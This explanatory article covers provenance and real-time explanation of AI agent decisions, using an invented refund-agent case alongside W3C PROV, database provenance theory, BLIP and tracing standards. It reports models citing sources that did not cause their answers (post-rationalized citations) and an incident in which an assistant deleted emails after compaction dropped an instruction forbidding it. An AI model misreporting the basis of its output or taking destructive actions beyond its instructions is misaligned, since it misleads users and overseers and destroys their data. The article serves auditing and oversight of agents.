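# Explaining AI agent decisions in real time from data provenance

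## What does it mean to ask where an agent's decision came from?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions over several steps. At each step, the model reads some text and either writes an answer or requests a *tool call*, in which the surrounding program runs other software, such as a web search or a database lookup. The result goes back to the model, which picks the next step. A *run* is one execution of this loop, from the user's request to the final answer or action. The *context* is all the text and data that the model receives at one step. It usually includes the operator's instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results, and sometimes notes that the agent saved in an earlier session.

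*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of data came from and what people or programs did to it. With this record, someone can ask which data and steps led to an agent's decision, and where those data came from. Explaining a decision in real time means answering during the run, while there is still a chance to stop a payment or correct a mistake before it reaches anyone.

"Where did this decision come from?" can mean what information the model had, what changed its output, or what justifies that output. People easily confuse these meanings, partly because in simple cases one document answers all three questions.

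### A refused refund

The following case is invented. An online shop lets an agent handle refund requests. On 5 June a customer asks for 80 euros back, and the agent refuses because the shop's 30-day limit has passed. By the time it refuses, its context holds six items:

| Label | Item | Content |
|---|---|---|
| M | The customer's message | A request for an 80-euro refund |
| P | The shop's policy page | Refunds only within 30 days of delivery |
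| F | A help page | The same 30-day limit |
| N | A stored note | The parcel arrived on 2 May |
| D | The result of a day counter | 34 |
| A | The result of an account check | The account is active and the order belongs to it |

The arithmetic is right, since 5 June is 34 days after 2 May. But the agent wrote note N in an earlier session, using the carrier's web page (K), and K is not in the model's input on 5 June. The refusal therefore rests on a delivery date that the agent copied once from another company's website and has not checked since. The 30-day limit reached the model twice, through the policy page and the help page.

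### The W3C vocabulary

The usual vocabulary for provenance records comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body. *PROV-DM* (2013), the data model of W3C's PROV standard, has three core classes. An *Entity* is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects. An *Activity* happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An *Agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or what another Agent does.

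Because an Entity has fixed aspects, a web page that changes from one day to the next is more than one Entity. The version of the carrier's page that the agent read is therefore a different Entity from today's version.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of Betty, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She uses the provenance record to trace the chart back to the activity that drew it, then to a set of figures grouped by region, then to the activity that grouped them, and finally to a government dataset and a list of regions. She can do this by following the links, because each one points from a later thing to an earlier one. The record also shows that Derek carried out both activities on behalf of a firm, Chart Generators Inc. This gives Betty a short list of places to look for an error, but doesn't establish whether the chart is wrong.

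Five links do most of the work, and all of them have a counterpart in the refund case:

| Link | Joins | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| used | Activity to Entity | The model call that wrote the refusal used the policy page P |
| wasGeneratedBy | Entity to Activity | The number D wasGeneratedBy the day-counter call |
| wasDerivedFrom | Entity to Entity | The note N wasDerivedFrom the carrier's page K |
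| wasInformedBy | Activity to Activity | The final model call wasInformedBy the day-counter call, whose output it used |
| wasAttributedTo | Entity to Agent | The policy page P wasAttributedTo the shop |

The day-counter call and the number it returned are separate nodes here, although an ordinary log tends to put the call, its arguments and its output on one line. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance for language-model agents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that turning a log into a provenance graph always involves splitting such lines, because the call is an event, while the output has content that a reader can compare with other content.

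In PROV, "Agent" means any responsible party, and the primer lists people, organisations, software and inanimate objects as examples. In the refund case, the shop, the carrier and the customer are all PROV Agents. So is the refund program, which belongs to PROV's subtype for running software. PROV can also express that the program acts on behalf of the shop, in which case the shop keeps some of the responsibility for the refusal. From here on, "Agent" has the PROV meaning and "agent" means the program.

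A chain of used and wasGeneratedBy links is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used that paint and generated the picture, yet nobody would normally say the picture was derived from the unused paint. W3C does not specify what would be sufficient, and PROV treats derivation as something people have established "by unspecified means". This is a small problem for a charting program, since a programmer can read the code and see which columns end up in the chart. It is a much larger problem for a language model that takes in its whole context and writes a refusal, because a bare record of that call is the same whether or not a given page influenced the refusal.

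PROV's wasInfluencedBy link is too broad to explain a decision, because every used link already counts as an influence. By that standard, the account check A influenced the refusal simply because the model received it. Explaining the decision requires a narrower sense of influence, in which an input influenced an output if changing or removing the input would have changed the output.

### Given, influencing, supporting

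*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents. It lists "What specific input data led an agent to make a particular decision?" among the queries a provenance graph should support. The word "led" makes this question harder to answer than it seems. A graph of "used" links shows what the model received, but most people who ask what led to a decision want to know more than that.

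What the model received is still the right place to start, because software can record it as it happens, but mistakes are possible even here. Suppose the shop's search tool returns the current policy page and an outdated one with a 60-day limit, and the program drops the outdated page before it calls the model. Both pages appear in the search log, but only the current one was in the context. Wang and colleagues likewise do not count a passage as used if the program retrieves it and then filters it out. They also insist that a used link does not indicate influence or support; a step may consume ten documents and depend on only one.

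The account check A is probably a case of this. If the shop deleted it from the context and ran the last step again, the agent would very likely still refuse, since nothing was wrong with the account. If the shop changed the day counter's result from 34 to 24, the agent would very likely pay. Both are guesses until someone reruns the step with those changes. Wang and colleagues also separate two kinds of influence. Something can cause a step to happen at all, as the customer's message M did by starting the run, or it can shape how the step goes. Without note N, for example, the agent would not have had the date 2 May to pass to the day counter.

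Support differs in that it is a relation between contents. By Wang and colleagues' definition, a source supports a claim if taking the source's content as given raises the warrant for the claim above a threshold. Judges must fix this threshold in advance, or two careful judges may disagree about the same pair of texts. A third party can judge support by reading the source and the claim, without access to the run. In the refund case, the claim that the request came too late is supported only by the policy page's 30-day limit and the count of 34 days together.

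Evidence can therefore support or undermine a decision even if the model never received it. A signed delivery slip dated 12 May in the carrier's depot would bear on whether the refusal was justified, but no record of the run would contain it.

### Cause without support

Another customer of the same shop asks for a refund on day 20. The agent's memory contains a false note that this customer complained about four earlier orders. The agent refuses the refund when the note is in its context and pays it otherwise, so the note caused the refusal. But the note doesn't support the refusal, because the shop's policy has no rule about past complaints. Even if the note were true, it would give no reason to think that the refund was not due.

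Wang and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an incorrect memory item triggers an action. They advise recording the causal link but omitting the support link unless someone has judged that the content warrants the action. When the error is found, further links mark the item as contradicted and any claim that depended on it as no longer usable. The old item stays in the graph, so a later reader can still see that it triggered the action.

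The note about complaints is false, but it gives no support because it is irrelevant, and it would be just as irrelevant if it were true. Note N, by contrast, can give support even if it is false. Suppose the carrier's page was wrong and the parcel arrived on 12 May, which makes the request 24 days old and the refund due. On a test that takes content as given, N still supports the claim that the parcel arrived on 2 May, and together with the policy page it still supports the refusal. An explanation built from support links alone could therefore have every link right while the customer was still owed 80 euros. The derivation link from N to K cannot show that the date is wrong, but it does show whose page to check.

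Philosophers have long drawn a similar distinction about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. An older entry in the same encyclopedia describes Galahad, who is busy with something wholly pointless that he mistakes for a good means to his ends. His false beliefs and "crazy desires" explain what he is doing but do not justify it. The parallel with an AI agent is useful but loose, because influence, in the sense of what would have changed the output, is weaker than a motivating reason. For example, a stray formatting mark in a document might tip a model's answer, but nobody would call the mark the model's reason.

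### Support without cause

The opposite mismatch is harder to spot. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a question about Germany's capital. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents and the model uses them to answer. Here, one document contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model answers "Berlin" and cites that document. The model may have taken the answer from the document. Or it may have produced the answer from its training and then cited a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases, and the citation is correct.

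They call a citation "faithful" only if the cited document was among the retrieved documents the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

The researchers looked for unfaithful citations in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give answers with sources. The model first answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a few words of an answer onto the end of another passage and ran the model again. If it now cited the altered passage for those words, they took this as a sign that it had been matching wording. When the model repeated the same statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, and 57% of the time if the model had rated the passage relevant but had not cited it before.

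Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, planting four words and scoring more strictly. They counted a case only if the sentence that best matched the original claim carried the new citation, and they kept cases in which the planted words did not reappear. When they planted the words in uncited passages from the same search, between 9% and 15% of cases counted on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and about 3% on a set of web texts. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. They pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary.

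The results range from 3% to 57%, so they don't give a general rate, and most agents now run on newer or larger models than these. Khan and Bhuyan also concede another reading. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model instructed to answer from the passages is arguably following its instructions when it cites that summary. Even on this charitable reading, the citation only shows where a reader can find the words of the answer, which is less than most readers take a citation to mean.

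The same doubt applies to the refund agent. Suppose its message to the customer cites "our returns policy". Wang and colleagues would class this as a *declared* link, the kind a model reports about itself, which they rank as the weakest. The program's log provides a *logged* link, which confirms that the policy page P was in the context. But the model could have taken the 30 days from P, from the help page F, or from the many shop policies in its training data. Identifying which one it used requires an *inferred* link, which someone works out afterwards with a test, such as removing a page and running the step again.

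## When can the origin of a result be computed exactly?

Software can work out exactly which stored rows produced each row of a database query's answer, with no need for such a test, because a query is built from a few operations with fixed rules. Database researchers developed the core of the theory behind this in the 2000s, long before queries included language models.

The refund agent's account check A is a database query, so it can serve as the example. Suppose the shop extends the check to flag customers who have disputed a refund before. The database holds these rows:

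| Row | Table | Content |
|---|---|---|
| c | Customers | Customer 417, status active |
| r1 | Disputes | Customer 417, order 2201 |
| r2 | Disputes | Customer 417, order 2350 |

The query pairs each customer row with every dispute row that has the same customer number. This operation is a *join*, and here it gives two combined rows, c with r1 and c with r2. The query then does a *projection*, which keeps only the customer number and the status. Without the order numbers, the two combined rows are identical, so the database merges them into one output row t, "417, active".

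### Where and why

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished two kinds of origin. The *where-provenance* of a value is the set of cells the query copied it from. Each cell is written as (table, row, column), so the where-provenance of the word "active" in t is {(Customers, c, status)}.

*Why-provenance* concerns the existence of the whole row. A *witness* for t is any part of the database that is enough to produce t. In symbols, if I is the database and Q(J) is the query's result on a part J of it, then J is a witness when J ⊆ I and t ∈ Q(J). Here {c, r1} is a witness, and so is {c, r2}. So is the entire database, since adding irrelevant rows does no harm, and the number of witnesses can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the database. Buneman and colleagues keep only a small collection that software can compute from the query, chosen so that every witness contains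 a member of it. This collection is the why-provenance:

Why(t) = {{c, r1}, {c, r2}}

The where-provenance of "active" does not include the dispute rows, although t would not exist without at least one of them. *Lineage*, an older notion that Cui, Widom and Wiener defined for data warehouses in 2000, would give the set {c, r1, r2}. This set contains the right rows but doesn't show that r1 and r2 are alternatives.

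Both kinds of provenance can be computed exactly, but only for the query as written. The survey *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2007) shows that both depend on how the programmer wrote the query. The number 417 appears in both tables, so the output is the same whichever table the query copies it from. If the query copies it from Customers, its where-provenance is a cell in c. If the query copies it from Disputes, its where-provenance is a cell in r1 and another in r2. A redundant join can also add redundant witnesses to the why-provenance, but the minimal witnesses, those from which no row can be removed, stay the same however the programmer phrases the query.

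### Provenance as a polynomial

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give each input row a label and do arithmetic on the labels as the query runs. Joining two rows multiplies their labels. Merging identical rows, whether after a projection or after a *union* of two tables, adds them. Writing R(t) for the label of row t in table R, and ⋈ for a join, the rules are:

(R₁ ⋈ R₂)(t) = R₁(t₁) · R₂(t₂)

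(R₁ ∪ R₂)(t) = R₁(t) + R₂(t)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the parts of t that come from each table, and a row that is not in a table has the label 0. If every input row starts with its own name as its label, the flagged row t ends up with a polynomial:

How(t) = c·r1 + c·r2

This is its *how-provenance*. There are two derivations, and both need c. Listing the variables in each term gives the why-provenance, but the polynomial can hold more information. In one of Cheney and colleagues' examples, a row has the polynomial t1² + t1·t3, so one of its derivations uses the input row t1 twice. The why-provenance, {{t1}, {t1, t3}}, does not show that t1 is used twice.

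The labels can come from any *commutative semiring*, which is a set with an addition, a multiplication, a 0 and a 1 that obey the usual laws of arithmetic, but without subtraction or division. Green and colleagues prove that software can compute the polynomial once and substitute values later. The result is always the same as if the query had run on rows carrying those values from the start. One stored polynomial therefore answers several questions about the flag:

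| Question | Substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What if the shop deletes r1? | r1 = 0 | c·r2, so the flag stays |
| What if the shop deletes c? | c = 0 | 0, so the flag disappears |
| How many derivations are there? | Every label = 1 | 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 |
| Who may see the flag? | c = staff, r1 = legal, r2 = staff | staff |

The last line uses a different arithmetic. Suppose the access levels, from loosest to strictest, are public, staff and legal. Using two rows together requires clearance for both, so multiplication picks the stricter level. Either derivation alone is enough, so addition picks the looser one. Here c·r1 is legal and c·r2 is staff, so their sum is staff. If the shop deleted r2, only the legal team could see the flag.

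Probabilities can't be put straight into the polynomial. Suppose c is certain, and r1 and r2 have independent 60% and 50% chances of being genuine. The polynomial would give 1.1, but a probability can't exceed 1. Green and colleagues instead label each row with an event, and read addition as "or" and multiplication as "and". The chance that at least one dispute is genuine is then 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%.

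They also show that a flat list of sources can hide how a result depends on its inputs. In their example, two output rows both depend on the input rows r and s, but one has the polynomial 2r² + rs and the other 2s² + rs. If r is found to be untrustworthy and its label is set to 0, the first output row disappears and the second remains.

*ProvSQL* (2025) presents a working system that tracks both the provenance and the probability of data. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) describes two more: Smoke, which captures lineage while the query runs, and GProM, which rewrites the query to compute lineage on demand.

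### Missing results

A polynomial explains a row in the answer, but people often want to know why a row is missing. Suppose an employee remembers that customer 522 disputed a refund in March but finds no flag. The missing row has the label 0, which contains no variables to trace. Adriane Chapman and H. V. Jagadish studied this kind of question in their 2009 paper *Why Not?*, and an answer to it is called *why-not provenance*.

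The query may be the cause. For example, the dispute may be in the table while the query covers only the last month. Software can detect this by following the dispute row through the query's operations until one of them drops it.

The cause may also lie in the data, which makes the search much harder. Perhaps nobody entered the dispute, or someone typed 552 for 522. Any dispute row for customer 522 would have produced the flag, whatever its order number and date, and so would correcting any existing row. The software has to choose among an enormous number of possible repairs. It could choose the smallest, but that may not be the repair that fixes the actual error. The employee also has to specify the missing row in advance. The same difficulty arises with agents, for instance when someone asks why a delivery slip never reached the context.

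Ordinary provenance also has to account for missing data when a query uses negation. If the shop lists all customers without a dispute, each customer is included because the list of disputes has no row for them. Cui, Widom and Wiener's rule for lineage includes the whole list of disputes, which is safe but not very informative. Green and colleagues' polynomials have no subtraction, so they do not cover such queries. *PAGR* (2026), a paper on provenance for retrieval, cites an extension that adds a *monus*, a kind of subtraction that stops at zero.

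### Where exactness ends

The final model call received the six items M, P, F, N, D and A and returned a refusal. The product M·P·F·N·D·A would mean that removing any one item makes the refusal disappear, which is probably false of the account check. The sum M + P + F + N + D + A would mean that each item is enough on its own to cause the refusal, which is absurd. A more complicated expression might be right, but no rule exists for deriving it, because a model call is not made of joins and unions. Without further tests, the only safe answer is the flat set {M, P, F, N, D, A}, which means that every item may have mattered.

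A language model is a program made of simple operations, mainly additions and multiplications, and software could in principle track every one. But in a typical language model each output depends numerically on every word before it, so the tracking would return the whole context as the origin of each output.

A run therefore alternates between exact and uncertain steps. The path from c, r1 and r2 to the flag in A is exact, and so is the day counter's step from two dates to the number 34. But a model chose which dates to pass to the counter, and a model wrote note N after reading the carrier's page K, so those steps are uncertain. The date 2 May appears in both the note and the call to the counter, which makes copying very likely, but where-provenance requires actual copying, not just equal values. If the customer's message had also mentioned 2 May, the match alone would not show which of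 the two the model had used.

Even in a database, the origin of a result can't always be computed exactly now that queries can call language models. *Factorized and Vectorized Execution* (2026) describes *semantic operators*, which make these calls to, for example, summarise or classify each row. The operator turns the relevant columns into text and puts them in a prompt. It usually puts several rows into one call to avoid paying for the same instructions repeatedly. If the shop classified complaints in batches of twenty, the other nineteen complaints in the prompt could affect each classification, so a cautious lineage record would have to list all twenty for each result. Sending one complaint per call would narrow the lineage to one row but cost more.

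Some of these systems offer guarantees, but not about the origin of a result. LOTUS, one of the best known, optimises its semantic operators with accuracy guarantees, as *TOKI* (2026) notes. These limit how much accuracy the optimisation can lose, but don't identify which rows an answer came from.

### What a search can guarantee

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, offer a guarantee about origin. They accept that software cannot track provenance through the model, so they search for it after the model has answered. Let L(T, Q) be the model's answer to question Q from the full text T. Their system, BLIP, looks for a set of sentences P from T such that L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q). P is a witness in Buneman and colleagues' sense, except that a model call replaces the query.

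BLIP divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. Its simplest version adds blocks in ranked order until the model gives the original answer again. Then it deletes sentences, in growing batches, until removing any single remaining sentence would change the answer. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), this took around 8 seconds and cost 1.3 times as much as answering the question. The sentences it kept made up about 3% of the text. Starting from the full text and testing one sentence at a time took more than two hours.

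Asking the model for its sources worked much worse than BLIP. Lin and colleagues had three models list the sentences behind their answers, and the listed sentences reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases. The sentences BLIP returns always reproduce the answer, because BLIP checks that they do before returning them.

This guarantee is weaker than the one a database gives. In a query made only of operations like joins and unions, adding rows never removes a result, so a witness is still a witness after rows are added to it. With a model, adding text can change the answer. When Lin and colleagues took a minimal set of sentences and added others from the same text at random, the answer stayed the same 88% to 94% of the time on average, depending on the model. BLIP can therefore stop at a set that is larger than necessary. If sentence 1 alone gives the answer, and sentences 1 to 3 together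 give it, but no two of them do, BLIP returns all three.

The sentences can also be the wrong evidence. A model asked when a paper came out may take the right year from a reference-list entry for a different paper. That entry reproduces the answer, so it passes BLIP's check, and only a human reader would reject it. Averages have a different problem. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and the single number 3 reproduces it, even though the average depends on all five numbers.

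Even when a set of inputs reproduces an answer, it may not explain the original call. In the refund case, the customer's message, the day count and the policy page might be enough for a refusal. The help page might work in place of the policy page, since both contain the 30-day limit. The refusal would then have two witnesses, {M, D, P} and {M, D, F}, like the flag with its two disputes. BLIP's basic search returns one of them. A longer search can return several, though it may miss some, and neither search shows which page the model relied on when it had both. Measuring influence by removing inputs has the same problem and needs fuller, separate treatment.

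BLIP was tested on two sets of 100 questions about tables, for which the correct source rows were known. Using GPT-4o mini, now an old model, it found exactly those rows 96% to 100% of the time. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the use. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) suggests that estimated lineage may be enough for detecting information leakage, while changing the order of a program's operations requires exact lineage.

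A designer can also make more of a result exactly traceable by having the model write a query instead of an answer. Lin and colleagues recommend this for questions that turn on numerical conditions. The model translates the question into SQL, the standard database language, and the database runs it with ordinary provenance tracking. The refund shop could go further and have a few lines of fixed code compare the day count with the limit, so that the refusal could be traced exactly to those two numbers. A model would still have supplied the delivery date, but an employee can check one date against the carrier's page much faster than they can reconstruct a refusal.

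## What has to be recorded while the agent runs?

An employee can check the delivery date against the carrier's page only if a program saved the connection between the note and that page when the agent wrote it. Much of the information a provenance graph needs, such as the exact text of the context or the version of a web page the agent read, exists only briefly during a run.

Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, states that when a model's output determines what happens next, the record must at least identify the model version, its input, the decision rule or threshold, and the branch taken. Otherwise, the record may show that task B followed task A but not why the system chose B over C.

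The refund agent can easily save three of these. The rule is harder to save because no line of code contains it. The 30-day limit is in the context, and perhaps also in what the model learned during training, so the closest substitute for the rule is the full text of the context.

### Capture in PROV-AGENT

PROV-AGENT adds classes for AI agents to the W3C vocabulary:

| Class | PROV kind | What it stands for |
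|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | The program that acts |
| AgentTool | Activity | One execution of a tool |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to a model |
| Prompt | Entity | What the program sent to the model |
| ResponseData | Entity | What the model returned |

A model call uses a Prompt and generates ResponseData, which is attributed to the agent. If a tool relied on the model's response, a wasInformedBy link connects the AgentTool execution to the model call. Ordinary computing steps, such as simulations, are in the same graph under the class Task, so a chain of links can run from a sensor reading through a model call to a machine setting.

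Souza and colleagues built the capture software by extending Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. It works with tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Capture has five steps:

1. When the tool server starts, Flowcept creates an AIAgent with an ID and a name.
2. A programmer puts the decorator `@flowcept_agent_tool` above each tool function. A decorator is a line that makes extra code run whenever the function runs. Here the extra code saves the function's inputs and outputs and links them to a new AgentTool activity.
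3. The programmer also puts the object that calls the model inside a wrapper, FlowceptLLM. The wrapper saves the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is.
4. The software sends these records to a message broker, a service that collects messages from many programs so that others can read them.
5. A central service reads the messages, converts them to a common format and stores them in one database.

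The records enter the message stream during the run, so Flowcept's question-answering agent can read them before the run ends.

The database is simpler than the model behind it. Flowcept's *Data Schemas* lists only two types of record, Workflow and Task. These records contain the prompts, responses and other data, and ID fields hold the links. If two steps used the same policy page, the page may appear in two records, and a query has to match the two entries.

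A Prompt is also a single Entity. If the refund program saved its whole context as one Prompt, the record would not show where the policy page ended and the help page began. In Souza and colleagues' example, the tool function receives its data as separate arguments and then combines them into a prompt. The decorator saves those arguments, so the record keeps them separate. The refund program would need something similar, such as a list of the items in each prompt.

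### The 3D-printing case

Souza and colleagues applied PROV-AGENT to a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The printer builds a part in layers, and sensors collect data on each layer. A physics model then predicts the effects of possible control decisions for the coming layers, and an analysis routine scores the options. An agent using GPT-4o reads the scores, its previous decisions and guidance from users, then chooses an option.

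Each decision feeds into the next, so a single error can spread through a print with thousands of layers. Someone who finds a faulty decision can follow the graph back through the model's response and the physics model's output to the sensor data, then forward to the layers the decision affected.

The evaluation is preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so the example queries use a workflow that imitates the planned one. Souza and colleagues show that the graph can be used to answer five kinds of question, but they don't measure how many links the software misses or how much it slows the run.

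One of the five queries searches the model's response for the "reasoning behind the decision". The response is part of the record, but any reasons in it are the model's own account and may not be what produced the decision.

### Nine types of link

PROV-AGENT relies on PROV's general links, which don't separate what a step received from what changed it. Wang and colleagues use nine more specific links. They group them into four families by the kind of evidence that establishes each one, and they label every link with its origin:

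| Family | Link | When it holds | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | An item's content gives good reason to believe a claim or take a step | Inferred, declared |
| Semantic support | Contradict | The contents of two items cannot both be true | Inferred, declared |
| Semantic support | Invalidate | A later item, with at least as much authority, makes a claim, note or planned step unusable | Inferred, declared |
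| Content derivation | Derive | One item's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's | Inferred, declared |
| Causal dependence | Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | Logged, inferred |
| Causal dependence | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or an earlier step | Inferred |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The software gave an item to a step | Logged |
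| Procedural dependence | Generate | A step produced an item | Logged |
| Procedural dependence | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Logged, inferred |

The signed delivery slip from the carrier's depot shows how some of these links differ. Suppose an employee adds it to the shop's records. Its date, 12 May, contradicts the 2 May date in note N. If the shop trusts a signed slip at least as much as the carrier's web page, the slip also invalidates the note. When the agent saves a corrected note in the same place, the new note updates the old one. The shop may need all three links later, for instance to find out which refusals relied on the old date and when the correct date became available to the agent.

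Derive can also hold without Support. If the carrier's page had listed 12 May and the agent had copied it as 2 May, the note would still derive from the page, but the page would not support it. An explanation that named only the note's source would look complete but hide the mistake.

Only Use and Generate links always come directly from the software. The software can log a Trigger link if a fixed rule starts the step, such as a rule to retry after an error. If the model chooses the step, someone has to infer what triggered it. Wang and colleagues advise against a single accuracy figure for a whole graph because it would mix logged facts with judgements.

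Wang and colleagues record the order of events in a timestamp on each node, not as a link between nodes. In the refund case, the account check may have finished a second before the refusal without affecting it, while the note that gave the agent its date was written in another session. Order can rule out a connection, because a step can't use an item that doesn't exist yet, but it can't establish one. A missing link between two steps means only that nobody has established a connection.

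A Use link provides more information than order alone, but it still overstates influence, as the account check probably illustrates. The Depend-on links to items are a subset of the Use links.

Recorded use links can also miss a real influence. Suppose a slow lookup takes up most of the run's time limit, so the program limits the next search to three results instead of ten. The search depended on the lookup even though it used none of the lookup's output. Wang and colleagues note that only replay can establish this kind of dependence between steps.

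Nobody can yet say how accurately any system builds the whole graph. Wang and colleagues reviewed a catalogue of 25 benchmark entries in areas such as retrieval, tool use, memory and security, and found none that tests the complete chain. None released correct labels for at least three of the nine types of provenance link, which the top rating for those links required. Citation benchmarks, for example, label support, and security benchmarks label the influence of untrusted data. The catalogue isn't exhaustive, since it grew from 15 starting works by following citations, and the researchers had no independent second rater.

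### What breaks the chain

Long sessions exceed what a model can read at once, so many agents delete or summarize old material before the context reaches the model. This is called *compaction*. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites a publicly reported incident in which an assistant with mailbox access deleted business emails after compaction had removed an instruction not to delete them. Nobody had an objective way to tell what the compaction had dropped.

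A log of the user's messages would have been misleading here, because it would still have contained the instruction. The program has to save the context in the form it sends. It also has to record compaction as a separate step, with the longer text as input and the shorter text as output. Hou and colleagues' system displays compaction as a separate point on the session's timeline. It tries to make compaction safer by shortening only documents that recent answers have stopped drawing on, and never the user's instructions.

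Sources can also change after the agent reads them. If the record contains only the web address of the carrier's page, an employee who opens it in June may see a different date from the one the agent saw. PROV-AGENT has the same weakness wherever it stores a pointer to a file instead of the file itself. Saving a copy solves the problem, but the copy takes up space and may contain personal data. A *content hash*, a short code computed from the text that almost certainly changes if the text does, takes less space. With a hash, the employee can tell whether the page has changed but can't recover the old version.

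Some steps happen on the model provider's computers, where the operator can't see them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a set of standard names for log fields, warns that even the provider's name in a log may be wrong, because one company's interface can pass requests on to another company's model. It therefore has separate fields for the requested model and the model that answered. Some services also keep the conversation history on their own servers, so the operator's program sends only the newest message and never has the full context to save.

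The last gap occurs when nobody has connected a tool to the capture software. The tool may work perfectly and leave no record. The same gap is easy to overlook when Flowcept's instrumentation setting is off. According to its documentation, the decorators then do nothing and the functions run as usual, without any capture. The missing nodes look just like steps that never happened. The shop could catch some of these gaps by comparing the tool calls the model requested with the tool executions in the database, but this would still miss a second service that a tool contacts on its own.

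All of these can happen within a single run, but stored notes and work delegated to other agents extend the provenance chain across several runs. Even a complete record may still need protection against later changes.

### How an ordinary trace differs

Most developers already have some record of what their agents do, though it is usually a trace rather than a provenance graph. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for traces, divides them into *spans*, each covering one timed operation and able to contain other spans. In the example from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, the top span is `invoke_agent`. It contains a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. VS Code Copilot exports traces in this form.

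A trace like this is useful for finding out why an agent took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, but much less useful for explaining a refusal. By default, it contains the model's name, durations and token counts, but not prompts or tool arguments, because these may contain sensitive data. A developer can turn on recording of this content, though the software may still filter or truncate the messages.

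The same applies to retrieval. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the list of retrieved documents is optional, and each entry should have at least an ID and a relevance score. If the shop has since edited the policy page under the same ID, the ID still identifies the page but can't be used to recover the earlier wording.

Even when all content is recorded, the tree shows which operation ran inside which, but not how data moved between them. The day counter and the account check would sit side by side under the same agent span, with nothing to show that the counter's first date came from note N.

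| Question about the refusal | Trace with default settings | Trace with content switched on | Provenance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools ran, and for how long? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the help page F in the final context? | No | Yes, unless the software cut it | Yes, if the program saved the list of items |
| Where did note N come from? | No | Only if someone finds and reads the earlier session | Yes, if the shop captured the earlier session |
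| Did F change the decision? | No | No | Only if someone has tested it and added the link |

The field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI may still change, since the conventions have the status "Development". TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, advises developers to adopt them but keep track of the version. A shop could still build a graph from these traces if it turns on content recording and adds the missing links.

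### Rebuilding links from a log

Software can add some of those links afterwards. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, describe a prototype that takes a chronological log of tool calls and works out which results fed into which later calls. It first turns each call into an Activity and each input or output into an Entity. Then it looks for links in three passes:

1. It searches each result for identifying strings, such as a file name, web address or storage ID. If a later call contains the same string in its arguments, the software adds a link. It never links a call to something that appeared after it.
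2. It looks for weaker signs, such as a shared value, search term or column name. It saves these as candidates and doesn't treat them as established links.
3. It gives the draft graph and the candidates to a language model, which proposes changes. The software accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes, respects the order of events and follows the rules for which nodes a link may join.

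Readers can tell which of the three passes produced each link, so they can choose to trust only the exact matches. In one example, an agent solved a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The log only listed the tool calls in order, while the graph showed that several independent quantities fed into one constant, which two later energy calculations used.

AgentTrails would find less in the refund case. The day counter's result, 34, has no file name or ID, so the first pass has nothing to match. The second pass would make a candidate link from the date 2 May, which appears in the note and in the counter's arguments. AgentTrails also has an Activity only for tool calls, not for model calls, so the refusal would be missing from the graph unless the agent had sent it through a tool, such as an email program.

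Wu and colleagues have marked the 234 correct links in ten logs by hand. They call the early results promising but give no accuracy figures, and they haven't tested the system on very long logs. Better matching wouldn't help with a log that lacks tool arguments, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

Hou and colleagues reconstruct a different kind of link, from each sentence of an answer to the passage it came from. Their software runs alongside the agent and doesn't call the model again. For each sentence, it finds the passage closest in meaning in each input document, then picks the best of these matches. It also assigns some confidence to the possibility that the sentence came from the model's training instead of the documents.

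In a test on answers to Chinese questions, the software had to decide whether each sentence came from the user's message, a web page or the model itself. It was right for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on the model that wrote the answers. A method that compared each sentence with every input sentence was right for only 41% to 57%. A web page with thousands of sentences is far more likely than a two-sentence message to contain a close match by chance.

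Similar meaning is still weak evidence of origin, since the policy page and the help page would match the refusal about equally well.

### The refund decision as a graph

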